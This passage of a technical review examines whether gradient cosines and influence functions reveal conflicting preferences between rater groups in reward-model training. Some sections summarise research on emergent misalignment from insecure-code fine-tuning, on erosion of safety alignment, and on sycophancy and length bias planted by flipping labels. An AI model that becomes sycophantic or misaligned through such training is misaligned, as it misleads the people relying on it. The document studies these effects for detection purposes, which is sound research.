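| 10,000 | 1 | −0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | −0.73 |

The ratio $V/\lVert \mu \rVert^2$ is the gradient noise scale, which *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) estimates by comparing the lengths of gradients from small and large batches. In the example, the gradient from a batch of 50 comparisons would have an average squared length of 1 + 200 = 201, and the gradient from a batch of 500 would have 1 + 20 = 21. Solving the two equations gives $\lVert \mu \rVert^2 = 1$ and $V = 10{,}000$. Both estimates are unbiased, but their ratio is biased. The noise scale also varies with the learning rate, so analysts should measure it on their own model instead of using a figure from another one.

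*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that the noise scale is unreliable for choosing the training batch size, its original purpose. The paper criticizes the assumptions that link noise to training efficiency. A group comparison doesn't need those assumptions, because it uses the noise scale only to work out how much noise has shrunk the cosine.

Noise scales differ greatly between settings. In *LESSER*'s instruction data, two random batches of 128 examples had a median cosine of 0.81, which implies a noise scale of only about 30 examples by the formula above. The models had not yet trained on that data, so their shared error was still large. Near the optimum, the same number of comparisons will usually give a much noisier gradient direction.

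### Comparing only the most-changed parameters

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied why further training erodes a model's safety behaviour. They compared the gradients of individual training examples with the direction that would undo the model's alignment training. Over all parameters, the cosines were only about 0.006. They attributed the small values to the number of dimensions and proposed a top-$k$ cosine, which uses only the 1,000 parameters that alignment training had changed the most.

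In one layer of a Qwen2.5 model, using the top-$k$ cosine raised the average for examples with large gradients from 0.029 to 0.119. The aim was to test whether examples with larger gradients point more strongly towards undoing alignment, and the top-$k$ cosine was no better for this. Its correlation with gradient length was 0.41, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary cosine over the whole layer. The top-$k$ version also raises the level expected by chance, since random directions across 1,000 parameters have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

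The results also depended on which parameters the researchers measured. In Qwen2.5, the link was clearest in parts of the last layer's attention mechanism. In Llama 3.1, it appeared in the last layer's feed-forward weights and one part of its attention. The middle layers of both models showed no link. An analyst who tries several subsets of parameters on two rater groups and reports the most negative cosine will therefore tend to exaggerate the conflict.

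### Correcting for noise with split halves

Psychologists have long corrected correlations between noisy tests by dividing by the tests' reliability, and the same method works for gradients. The analyst randomly splits each group's raters into halves, $A_1$ and $A_2$ for group A and $B_1$ and $B_2$ for group B, and computes a gradient for each half. Two halves of the same group have the same true gradient, so the cosine between them shows how much noise alone has lowered it. The corrected cosine is

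$$\frac{\overline{\cos}(g_{A_i}, g_{B_j})}{\sqrt{\cos(g_{A_1}, g_{A_2})\;\cos(g_{B_1}, g_{B_2})}},$$

where the bar means the average over the four pairings of a half from A with a half from B.

In the example, each half has 250 comparisons, so its noise has a squared length of 40. The cosine between halves of the same group is 1/41 = 0.0244, the cosine between halves of different groups is −0.8/41 = −0.0195, and the correction returns −0.8. The correction works only if all the cosines come from samples of the same size. If the analyst divides the full groups' cosine of −0.038 by the halves' reliability of 0.0244, the result is −1.56, which is impossible for a cosine.

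The halves must also contain different raters. If the same raters' choices appear in both, their personal habits make the halves more alike than two independent samples would be. The correction then divides by too large a number and understates the conflict.

Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to pairs of individual examples. They divided the average cosine between examples from two datasets by a reliability computed from pairs within each dataset. Their baseline for unrelated datasets was 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither questions nor a type of answer format. The cosines for these pairs had a mean of −0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.008. Datasets with the same type of answer format had corrected cosines of around 0.4, far above this baseline.

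The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, simulated psychological tests with realistic noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10% of them were above 1. They also point out that adding participants makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias towards zero, which depends on the number of trials per person. For gradients, parameters correspond to participants and comparisons to trials, so including more parameters can't make up for having too few comparisons.

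The gradient correction is less stable when the noise covers fewer independent directions. There can be far fewer of these directions than parameters, because gradients from similar texts resemble each other. Suppose there are 2,500 in the example. The dot product between two halves of a group then has an expected value of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.8. About one time in five, it would be negative for at least one of the two groups, and the correction would be meaningless. With a million directions, the standard deviation would be 0.04 and the correction would work well. Averaging over many random splits helps somewhat.

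The correction also fails when the true gradients are zero, as they are when two groups want the same thing and the model has fully learned it. Reliability is then zero too, and the corrected cosine is noise divided by noise. Before interpreting a corrected cosine, the analyst should check that both reliabilities are clearly above zero, because otherwise the data contain no measurable direction to compare.

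With many groups, an analyst can instead pull noisy estimates towards a common value. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) does this for pairs of training tasks. It estimates the noise from the difference between split halves, subtracts it from the total variation across pairs, and pulls the estimates closer to the common value when little real variation is left. Ten rater groups give 45 pairs for estimating this variation, but the method doesn't work with two groups because variation across pairs can't be estimated from a single pair.

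### Shuffling raters between groups

The correction estimates how strongly two groups' gradients agree. A permutation test checks whether the grouping matters at all, by comparing the observed cosine with the cosines of random groups:

1. Compute one gradient per rater, averaged over that rater's comparisons.
2. Average these within each group and record the cosine between the groups.
3. Randomly reassign whole raters to two groups of the original sizes and recompute the cosine.
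4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a cosine at least as low as the observed one.

The model stays fixed, so shuffling requires no retraining. Each shuffled cosine can be computed from the dot products between pairs of raters' gradients, so once the analyst has a table of these, thousands of shuffles take seconds.

Prabhakaran and colleagues use this design to compare labels rather than gradients. They shuffle the raters' demographic profiles and keep each person's annotations together. Standard tests assume that annotations are independent, but annotations by the same person or of the same item are related.

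Shuffling individual choices would make chance differences look significant. Suppose each group has ten raters with 50 comparisons each, and one rater in group A always rejects answers with bullet points. In the real data, all 50 of that rater's choices count towards group A. If the analyst shuffles individual choices, about 25 of that rater's choices end up in each group, and the habit affects both groups about equally. The shuffled groups are then more alike than two random groups of people would be, so an ordinary difference between the real groups looks unusual.

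Such habits also add noise. If they account for 5% of the variance in single-comparison gradients, the squared length of the noise in a group gradient is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times what it would be with independent comparisons. The measured cosine in the example would shrink from −0.04 to about −0.01. With a fixed budget, recruiting more raters is therefore better than asking each one for more comparisons.

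The number of raters also limits how small the p-value can be. Three raters per group can be divided in only ten distinct ways, since it doesn't matter which group is called A. The p-value therefore can't go below 0.1. Five per group allow 126 divisions and a minimum of about 0.008. If raters saw different items, the analyst should swap raters between groups only when they rated the same set, because otherwise the test may detect a difference in items.

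A small p-value shows that the groups differ more than random groups would, but not that they are opposed. With enough data, two groups with a true cosine of 0.5 would also produce a small p-value. To claim that the groups' gradients point in opposing directions, an analyst needs a corrected cosine clearly below zero.

### Shared directions and paired contrasts

Gradients from ordinary text may all share a large component, as the batch gradients in *LESSER* did. One way to remove it, used in *LESSER*, is to estimate the average gradient of random batches from separate samples and subtract it before comparing selected batches.

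Subtracting the pool's average gradient doesn't work for two rater groups that together make up the whole pool. If the groups are equally large, the average is midway between their gradients, so subtracting it leaves two vectors of equal length that point in exactly opposite directions, even if the groups' original cosine was 0.9.

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappears if the prompts present the same code as teaching material. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared gradients from the datasets with and without this framing, using one part of a model's last layer and subtracting a mean. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often perpendicular or had negative cosine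 similarity. Giordani interpreted this as a sign of opposing learning signals. But if the mean was taken over both datasets, any difference between them would produce negative cosines, so the result would be evidence that the gradients differ, not that they oppose each other.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied the same two kinds of data without centring. Nadaf computed the direction of the first training step on each dataset, over all trained parameters of a 14-billion-parameter model. To test whether this step would make misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones, Nadaf took the cosine between the step and the gradient that favours the misaligned answer for 195 test items.

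| Source of the training step | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| The same code, presented as educational | 0.0179 |
| Ordinary chat with aligned answers | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code with prompts and answers mismatched | 0.0317 |
| A random direction | 0.000003 |

The cosine for insecure code is thousands of times larger than for a random direction, but this is not strong evidence that insecure code promotes misalignment, because harmless chat has a higher cosine and mismatched data a higher one still. Nadaf concludes that "the absolute level of a cosine carries no information about misalignment". A random direction is too weak a baseline, because any real text would have a larger cosine. For rater groups, the baseline should come from random groups of real raters.

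Nadaf's informative result came from a paired contrast, which subtracted the reading for educational code from the reading for insecure code on each prompt. This removed whatever the two readings had in common. The average difference was only 0.0014, but it was positive for 69% of 75 prompt clusters, and a permutation test gave a p-value of about 0.0001. The difference was 0.50 standard deviations with pairing and 0.08 without. Rounding errors matter with effects this small, so Nadaf avoided the low-precision arithmetic common in training.

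It is less clear that the contrast matters for behaviour. After 375 training steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The study used only one model.

The equivalent for two rater groups is to have both rate the same comparisons and, on each one, subtract one group's gradient from the other's. This cancels the shared error and leaves $2u$ in the notation of the previous section. The analyst can then test whether a step along this difference consistently raises or lowers the loss on held-out comparisons, shuffling whole raters rather than individual ratings.

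Nadaf also included a training step that was bound to favour misaligned answers, and its cosine of 0.073 confirmed that the method could detect a link. Analysts of preference data can run a similar check by forming two random groups and reversing a known share of one group's choices. If the method misses this artificial conflict, finding no conflict between the real groups is little evidence that they agree.

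### What to report

A report of gradient agreement between rater groups should state:

- how and when the analyst defined the groups, and how many other groupings, checkpoints and layers the analyst tried;
- the number of raters, comparisons and items in each group, and how many items both groups rated;
- the model, loss and checkpoint, the length of the pooled gradient, and whether the model had trained on these comparisons;
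- the parameters included, the weighting of raters, the numerical precision, and any centring or compression;
- the raw cosine, each group's split-half reliability, and the corrected cosine with its uncertainty;
- the range of cosines from shuffling whole raters, and the p-value;
- the smallest artificial conflict that the method could detect.

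## What can influence functions show about one group's effect on another?

Influence functions estimate how much group B's held-out loss would change if group A's comparisons counted for more or less in training. This is closer to what a developer needs to know than the cosine between the groups' gradients, which compares only their directions. But the estimate depends on whose choices the analyst holds out, because the formula treats those choices as correct. A rater who clicked the wrong button can get the same score as one who wants something different.

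### The influence formula

Suppose training has reached the pooled optimum, and the developer then gives group A's average loss a small extra weight $\epsilon$. This adds $\epsilon\, g_A$ to the total gradient, and the parameters have to move until the total is zero again. A small move $\Delta\theta$ changes the pooled gradient by about $H\Delta\theta$, where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of the pooled loss's second derivatives. The two changes must cancel, so

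$$\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} g_A.$$

Let $\tilde g_B$ be the average gradient over comparisons from group B that the model has not trained on. The change in B's held-out loss, per unit of extra weight on A, is then

$$\mathcal{I}(A \to B) = -\,\tilde g_B^{\top} H^{-1} g_A.$$

As in Koh and Liang's definition, a negative value means that the extra weight would help.

The Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the curvature is high, moving the parameters quickly raises the loss on the existing data, so extra weight on one group moves them very little. If the curvature is the same number $c$ in every direction, the formula reduces to $-\tfrac{1}{c}\,\tilde g_B \cdot g_A$. This is the plain gradient product with its sign reversed, up to a constant scale, so using the gradient product ignores differences in curvature between directions.

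Ignoring curvature can give the influence the wrong sign. For example, in a model with two parameters, where $g_A = (3, 1)$ and $\tilde g_B = (3, -1)$, the gradient product is 8, which suggests that A's data help with B. But if the curvature is 100 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, then $H^{-1}g_A = (0.03, 1)$ and the influence is $-(0.09 - 1) = 0.91$, so A's data hurt. The first parameter might control how strongly the reward model penalises garbled answers, which the rest of the data already determine. The second might control the choice between direct and cautious answers, which the groups disagree about and the data constrain less.

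### A group-by-group table

With several groups, an analyst can build a table with one row for each group's training data and one column for each group's held-out comparisons. Averaging each group's gradients first reduces the computation, so ten groups need only ten products with $H^{-1}$ to fill all 100 cells. *TiKMiX* (2025) uses the same shortcut to estimate how whole domains of text affect a language model's pretraining.

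The cells are easiest to read as the effect of removing a group. If group A supplies a share $a_A$ of the data, removing it changes its weight by $-a_A$, so the estimated change in B's loss is $a_A\,\tilde g_B^{\top}H^{-1}g_A$.

Return to the medical example, in which group A picks the direct answer 80% of the time and group B 20%, and let A supply 90% of the comparisons. The model has one parameter, the score gap between the two answers, and at the pooled optimum it predicts that raters pick the direct answer 74% of the time. In a model this small, the true effect of retraining is easy to calculate:

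| Group removed | Change in A's held-out loss: estimated | Retrained | Change in B's held-out loss: estimated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (90% of the data) | +0.017 | +0.822 | −0.152 | −0.637 |
| B (10% of the data) | −0.017 | −0.010 | +0.152 | +0.194 |

By the table's estimates, removing A would lower B's loss by 0.152, while removing B would lower A's loss by only 0.017. A's effect is about nine times as large because A has nine times as much data. Per unit of weight, the two effects are equal here, but only because each group's held-out comparisons resemble its training data. If A's held-out comparisons covered only casual conversation and B's covered only medicine, A's medical training data could change B's loss a great deal while B's medical training data barely changed A's loss.

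At the pooled optimum, the two estimates for each held-out group always add up to zero. The groups' weighted gradients cancel there, so their estimated effects on any held-out set cancel too. If one group's data appear to help with B's choices, another group's data must appear to hurt, even if everyone wants the same thing. A cell therefore shows how a group's data compare with the rest of the pool, not whether they are useful at all. For random halves of one population, the cells scatter around zero, so the table needs the same baseline of shuffled raters as the cosine.

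The estimates can also be badly wrong about size. The formula assumes a small change, but removing A's data means removing 90% of the dataset. The formula predicts that A's own loss would rise by 0.017, when the true increase is almost 50 times as large.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested the formula on logistic regression, where repeated retraining takes little compute. For each of five datasets, the study built 1,700 groups of training examples, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. Most groups consisted of similar examples, such as those sharing a feature value. The estimated effects of removing the groups put them in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the real effects, but the estimates were often far off in size and usually too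 small.

The tendency to underestimate did not extend to groups whose removal lowers the test loss. Those are the groups that matter for detecting conflict, because if A and B want different things, removing A should lower B's loss. In the medical example, the formula underestimates how much B gains from removing A and overestimates how much A gains from removing B.

Koh and colleagues also showed that influence estimates are not guaranteed even to rank groups' effects in the right order. On artificial data, they constructed groups for which the estimate had the opposite sign to a much more accurate approximation. When they removed copies of a single example, the error was largest if few of the remaining examples resembled it. The error may also be large for a rater group that is the only one to have rated some topic, since removing its data would leave few similar examples.

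Two further tests used naturally occurring groups. In the first, simple rules labelled sentences about chemicals and diseases, and each rule gave either only positive or only negative labels. A rule's influence depended on how many sentences it labelled, not how often it was right. A large rater group may look influential for the same reason.

The second test grouped data by person. In MultiNLI, a dataset of nearly 400,000 sentence pairs, crowdworkers wrote sentences that agreed with, contradicted or were neutral towards a given sentence. The estimated effect of removing a worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effect of retraining without them, depending on the genre of the test sentences. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict the worker's influence. Workers whose examples improved performance on some genres lowered it on others. These results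 are encouraging for a group-by-group table, but the workers were writing examples rather than choosing between responses, and the model was very simple and answered only 50% of the three-way test questions correctly.

Results for neural networks are less consistent. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates work well for models like logistic regression but can be poor in deep networks. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) retrained six small models after removing groups of similar training examples. The rank correlation between estimated and real effects ranged from strong on handwritten digits to near zero on the harder tasks. TracIn, which adds up gradient products during training, did about as well as the standard formula.

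Heo and colleagues trace much of the error to adding up individual effects. If 50 raters make the same choice on similar pairs, each choice looks important, but the last 20 add little once the model has trained on the first 30. To correct for this, Heo and colleagues added a term for every pair of examples, which in a simple classifier is the product of the two residuals and the similarity of the two inputs. This raised the correlation in all six cases, by up to 0.67. Raters in one group may well make many similar choices, so the standard formula could have large errors for them.

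Summing members' influences can also hide disagreement within a group. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo et al., 2026) points out that an estimate near zero can mean either that no member has much effect or that large effects cancel. It reports that one random tenth of a digit dataset contained two clusters of examples with opposite effects on several digits, and that groups with more varied individual effects had larger estimation errors. If half of group B wants more caution and half wants less, B's row could show little effect on any group, so each rater's influence is worth reporting alongside the group's total.

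### Approximating curvature in large models

For a language model, $H$ is far too large to store, let alone invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) replaced it with a structured approximation called EK-FAC and applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Other researchers estimate curvature only for a small adapter, or ignore curvature entirely. According to *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024), most recent work on language models uses gradients alone.

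*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on three tasks and that methods with and without curvature gave similar results. It offers a mathematical explanation for the similarity. To make $H$ invertible, researchers add a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. If the loss is flat in nearly all directions, the inverse is close to $1/\lambda$ times the identity matrix, so the formula approximately reduces to a scaled gradient product.

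This argument is weaker for preference data than it looks. For a reward model, the usual approximation to the Hessian is

$$H \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\,h_i h_i^{\top} + \lambda I,$$

with $q_i$ and $h_i$ as in the gradient of a single comparison. The gradient of each training comparison points along its own $h_i$, so it lies within the few directions that do have curvature. Whether curvature matters there depends on the size of $\lambda$, and an analyst can check by computing the table with several values.

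Influence estimates for large networks also differ slightly from the results of retraining. They approximate what would happen if the existing model adjusted to the new data weights while a penalty kept its parameters and outputs close to their current values. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) trained 270 small language models with different groups of sentences removed to check its influence scores, but cautions that the scores may not predict how large the effect of retraining will be and can miss effects that appear only when the whole group is removed. For rater groups, the sign and rank of a cell therefore deserve more trust than its size, and developers should retrain to confirm the cells they plan to act on.

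### Detecting planted bias in preference data

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed application of influence functions to preference data in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, each on 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. To imitate raters who favour long answers, they flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won. In a second experiment, they flipped 4.17% of the labels in favour of responses that language models had rated as more sycophantic, meaning flattering or too quick to agree with the user.

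They then estimated each training comparison's influence on held-out comparisons that went against the bias. The length set had 2,629 comparisons in which the rater had chosen the shorter response, and the sycophancy set had 171 in which the rater had chosen the less sycophantic one. The method flagged training comparisons that would raise the loss on these sets.

The AUC, the chance that a flipped comparison scores as more harmful than an unflipped one, was 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The next best scoring method, which used the reward model's confidence in each label, reached 0.616 and 0.585. But an AUC of 0.80 still means many false alarms when flipped labels are rare. The threshold that caught 80% of the labels flipped for length also flagged about 34% of the others. For a training set of this size, that is roughly 790 flipped comparisons and 4,700 unflipped ones, so only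 about one in seven flagged comparisons had a flipped label.

Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels. Four annotators, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the 100 comparisons with the most harmful scores and 100 random ones without seeing the original choices. For length, they preferred the response that the original rater had rejected in 47 of the flagged cases and 13 of the random ones. For sycophancy, the figures were 55 and 33. Min and colleagues call these cases "mislabeled". Some clearly were, because the original rater had chosen a long answer with factual errors over a short, accurate one. But the survey shows only that four new people disagreed with the original rater, and it did not record why.

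The method needs held-out comparisons that resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took 145 held-out comparisons from HelpSteer2, whose prompts are different and whose responses come from a newer model, the AUC for length fell from 0.80 to 0.620. Two groups that rated different kinds of conversation could therefore appear to have little effect on each other even if they disagree sharply.

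Computing the scores took fairly little computation and storage. Min and colleagues trained an adapter with 42 million parameters and compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, roughly preserving dot products. For 100,000 comparisons, compression reduced storage from 15.6 terabytes to 24 gigabytes. Computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. The same stored gradients can be reused for every column of a group-by-group table, so adding another held-out group takes little extra computation. About 50 held-out comparisons were enough for length and 100 for sycophancy, although a subtler disagreement would probably need more.

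### Alice and Bob

Another experiment by Min and colleagues comes closer to a value conflict than flipped labels, which imitate bias. They simulated two labellers, Alice and Bob, who judge responses by the same four HelpSteer2 scores but weight them differently. Alice's weights were 1.04 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity, so she prefers shorter answers, all else being equal. Bob had five alternative sets of weights, one of which was 1.1, 1, 3.1 and 3, and all of them rewarded verbosity. Bob labelled 8,218 comparisons for training and Alice labelled about 430 for validation. They agreed on about 73% of Bob's comparisons.

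The researchers computed the influence of each of Bob's choices on Alice's held-out loss and split the choices at the median into helpful and harmful halves. They then fitted a linear classifier to separate the halves using the four scores, and gave Bob the classifier's weights. Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points on average, and the cosine between their weights rose by 0.45. Two methods for detecting unusual training examples made agreement worse.

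This is good evidence that influence functions can detect a consistent difference in what two labellers want, since the weights were known in advance. It is also an easy case, because neither labeller makes mistakes and both see the same scores. Real raters may also disagree about whether an answer is correct.

Bob's choices are correct by his own standards and count as harmful only because the experiment made Alice the expert. If Bob had labelled the validation set and Alice the training set, the same procedure would presumably have taught Alice to prefer longer answers.

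### Whose choices count as correct?

This reversal follows from the formula, because opposite choices on the same pair give gradients that point in opposite directions. If two held-out raters disagree about a pair, any training comparison that helps the model predict one rater's choice will hurt its prediction of the other's.

Min and colleagues repeated the length experiment with 3,492 held-out comparisons in which the rater had chosen the longer response. The AUC fell to 0.202, so the method now usually scored the unflipped comparisons as more harmful than the flipped ones. The training data and the formula were the same, and both held-out sets contained real choices from the same dataset. Min and colleagues took this as a sign that the method had failed to separate length from quality. A simpler explanation is that the estimates were right, because data that favour long answers do help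 a model predict raters who chose long answers.

They also reversed the most harmful labels and retrained the reward model. Accuracy rose on one held-out set and fell on the other:

| Training labels | Accuracy where raters chose the shorter response | Accuracy where raters chose the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| After reversing the 9.84% with the most harmful scores | 64.1% | 38.1% |
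| Original labels, no planted bias | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Min and colleagues describe the fall as small compared with the gain. But weighting the two sets by size gives a combined accuracy of 47% for the first model and 49% for the other two. None of them did better than guessing overall, even with the original labels, so it is hard to tell from these results whether the correction improved the reward model. They mainly show that it moved the model from one kind of choice towards the other.

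Comparing columns of the table can help separate errors from dissent. An accidental choice should usually worsen predictions for every group, including the rater's own. A choice that reflects a value shared by the rater's group should improve predictions of that group's held-out choices and worsen predictions of another's. The held-out choices have to come from other raters, because otherwise one person's habits could look like a shared value. This test can't identify a rater who disagrees with their own group, and an accidental click will sometimes match what another group wants, so the test is more reliable for patterns across many choices than for a single one.

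### Pruning and selecting preference data

Studies that use influence to clean preference data normally use only one validation set, so they can't make this distinction. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) trained a small reward model on about 8,500 comparisons of summaries. They scored each comparison by its average influence on 100 random validation comparisons, removed the worst 10% and retrained. Accuracy rose by at most 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test comparisons. Random validation data mostly reflect the majority's view, so this procedure would tend to remove consistent minority choices along with the errors.

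They also compared influence with the plain gradient product. The two methods largely agreed on which training comparisons were most harmful but hardly agreed on the most helpful ones. Removing the 30% that the gradient product ranked as most helpful reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%. For finding harmful comparisons, the gradient product did about as well as random removal. A group-by-group table of gradient products may therefore lead to different conclusions from one that includes curvature.

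A high score doesn't always mean the data is useful either. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from that of *Diverging Preferences*) divided 5,000 comparisons into thirds by the product of each comparison's gradient with that of a validation set, then continued DPO training on each third. The third ranked least helpful raised the loss on test comparisons, as expected. But the third ranked most helpful lowered the loss at first and later raised it, and only the middle third lowered it steadily.

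Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of annotators, which makes any validation set an imperfect guide to human preferences. That explanation fits their data poorly, because the labels in their dataset, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4 rather than a mixed group of people. Overfitting to the validation set, which they also mention, is more plausible. They then built a substitute for the score that needs less compute and used it to select 64% of the data for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on this selection raised the model's win rate on one benchmark from 78% to 84%, while training on the discarded data gave 64%. A language model judged the winners, so the discarded comparisons had little value by that judge's standard. The selected comparisons also differed between models, so a group-by-group table depends on the model as well as the raters.

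Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024), in *INFFEED*, went further and changed labels automatically. They worked on hate speech, irony and other tasks on which annotators often disagree. For each item in part of the training data, they found the most influential other items and replaced its label with the one that won a vote among those items' labels. This improved F1, a measure of accuracy, by up to about four points. But the test labels recorded only one answer per item, so the score could not distinguish correcting errors from overruling a minority.

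Ghafouri and colleagues removed annotators instead of individual choices, and selected them by how inconsistent their ratings were, not by influence. After the most inconsistent annotators were removed, the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points out of 100. Inconsistency is at least evidence of label noise, whereas a harmful influence score could equally come from a consistent rater with an unpopular view. Before deleting the comparisons with the worst scores, a developer should check how many come from each group and how each group's held-out loss changes after retraining.

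## Has gradient disagreement tracked real conflict in practice?

No published study appears to have compared gradients or fitted updates between human rater groups on preference data and checked the result against independently known conflicts. Tests in which the conflicts were known used artificial ones, such as swapped image labels and simulated labellers. The nearest evidence on real people comes from models personalised to individual users. Studies of data clustering and safety training add some indirect support, but gradient conflict has predicted harm poorly in research on training one model for several tasks.

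### Models trained on one group or one person

Two studies trained a separate model for each group of people and compared the models' outputs. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) used DPO to fine-tune models on the ratings of different demographic subgroups. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) also used DPO, for groups that differ in one of five traits, including income, marital status and politics. Within each trait, all the groups' models trained on the same questions, with each group's most common answer treated as correct for that group. In 16 of 20 combinations of base model and trait, a group's own model matched the group's most common answer on held-out questions significantly more often than another group's model did. The gap was widest for politics. The models had learned real differences between the groups, but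 their outputs alone don't show whether gradients would have revealed those differences in advance.

Fitted weights are hard to compare directly. *Mostly Reading* (2026) trained 150 adapters, each on a single document, and computed the cosine between every pair. The average was 0.0066, which is hundreds of times the spread expected from random adapters, but adapters for closely related documents were almost as perpendicular as adapters for unrelated ones. Similarity of meaning explained only about 1.5% of the variation in adapter overlap. If adapters for two rater groups had a cosine near zero, we would therefore learn very little about the groups' values.

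The most relevant study is *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* by Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026). They trained a separate adapter for each user on tasks from LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. In two of the tasks, each user has a history of tagging films or sorting news articles, which shows how people label things rather than which responses they prefer.

One analysis looked for directions shared by many users' adapters. At each place where an adapter changed the model, 32 directions learned from other users captured 54% to 68% of the squared length of a new user's update, while random directions captured 0.8%. The researchers then randomly reassigned the same examples to invented users and trained adapters for them. Directions from the invented users captured 38% to 54%, so about two thirds or more of the overlap did not depend on who the users were.

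In a second analysis, the researchers tested whether the same directions help the same person repeatedly. For each new item, they computed how the loss would change if they strengthened each of eight shared directions in the user's adapter. They ranked the directions by this effect and correlated the rankings between items. For films, the average rank correlation was 0.145 between items from the same user and 0.008 between items from different users. For news, the averages were 0.400 and 0.059. Differences between a single user's items still accounted for 83% of the variation for films and 61% for news.

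These gradients contain something stable about a person, but the comparison exaggerates how much people differ. Each user's gradients came from that user's own adapter, so two users with identical tastes could get different rankings if their adapters had learned those tastes differently.

A third analysis avoids this problem by using one frozen model for everyone. The researchers computed the gradient for a small correction to the model's internal representations, averaged it over up to 32 of a user's past items, and multiplied it by the gradients for that user's new items. They first removed the average direction for each label so that two users would not look alike just because they used the same labels. The product was positive on both tasks when the history came from the same user. With another user's history, it was indistinguishable from zero for films and negative on average for news,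 even when the two users had a similar mix of labels.

This is good evidence for one premise of gradient agreement, that a person's past choices push a model in a direction that suits their later choices. It doesn't show that gradients detect conflict, because Sui and colleagues had no separate measure of what users wanted, and each user labelled different items. A user who tags horror films and one who tags comedies could have unrelated gradients without disagreeing about anything.

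### Clustering examples by their gradients

If opposed gradients reveal opposed wishes, then clustering training examples by gradient should find groups that do better with separate models. *GRADIENTSPACE* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) tested this on instructions with model answers. It computed each example's gradient over a small adapter, clustered the gradients, and trained one adapter per cluster. A separate small model then chose an adapter for each new prompt. Across tasks in mathematics, coding, finance and creative writing, this did 4.2% better on average than an earlier gradient-clustering method. Gradient similarity between examples correlated little with similarity in meaning, so the gradients added information that the text alone did not provide.

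Accuracy was the only test of the clusters, and specialised adapters can raise accuracy even if the clusters don't conflict. Splitting any dataset by gradient also makes the gradients within clusters more alike on average, even if they differ only by chance. Sridharan and colleagues' stronger theorem, that no cluster can have a higher gradient variance than the whole dataset, is false. Suppose the gradient is a single number: 0 for 90 examples, 2 for five and 4 for five. The two-way split with the least variance within clusters groups the last ten examples together, and their variance is 1, compared with 0.91 for the whole dataset. Similarly, the raters in a small cluster could be more divided than the raters as a whole.

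Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, clustered gradients from about 209,000 preference comparisons. Their method changes DPO so that it penalises a word in a rejected response less if the word's gradient aligns with the gradients of preferred responses. The standard version uses the average gradient over all preferred responses. If the data contained several distinct kinds of preference, that average would be too coarse, and using several cluster centres should work better. It made almost no difference:

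| Preferred directions | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| One overall average | 47.82 |
| Two clusters | 46.60 |
| Four clusters | 47.94 |
| Eight clusters | 47.89 |

This result can't show whether human raters agree, because no people made the choices. The dataset either treats a stronger model's answer as better than a weaker model's or uses a language model as judge. The benchmarks also mostly test mathematics, reasoning and code, where a conflict over values would hardly show. Even with human choices, the method could miss a conflict, because it clusters the gradients for producing the preferred responses and leaves out the rejected ones. Two raters who make opposite choices have opposite preference gradients, but the gradients for producing the two answers may be quite similar, since both are fluent answers to the same question.

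*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) trained separate reward models on three clusters of comparisons and attributes the gains to removing interference between groups. However, it formed the clusters from embeddings of the prompts and responses, so they group texts rather than people. The clusters also overlapped heavily, with a silhouette score of 0.199, where 1 means complete separation.

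### Forecasting the cost of safety training

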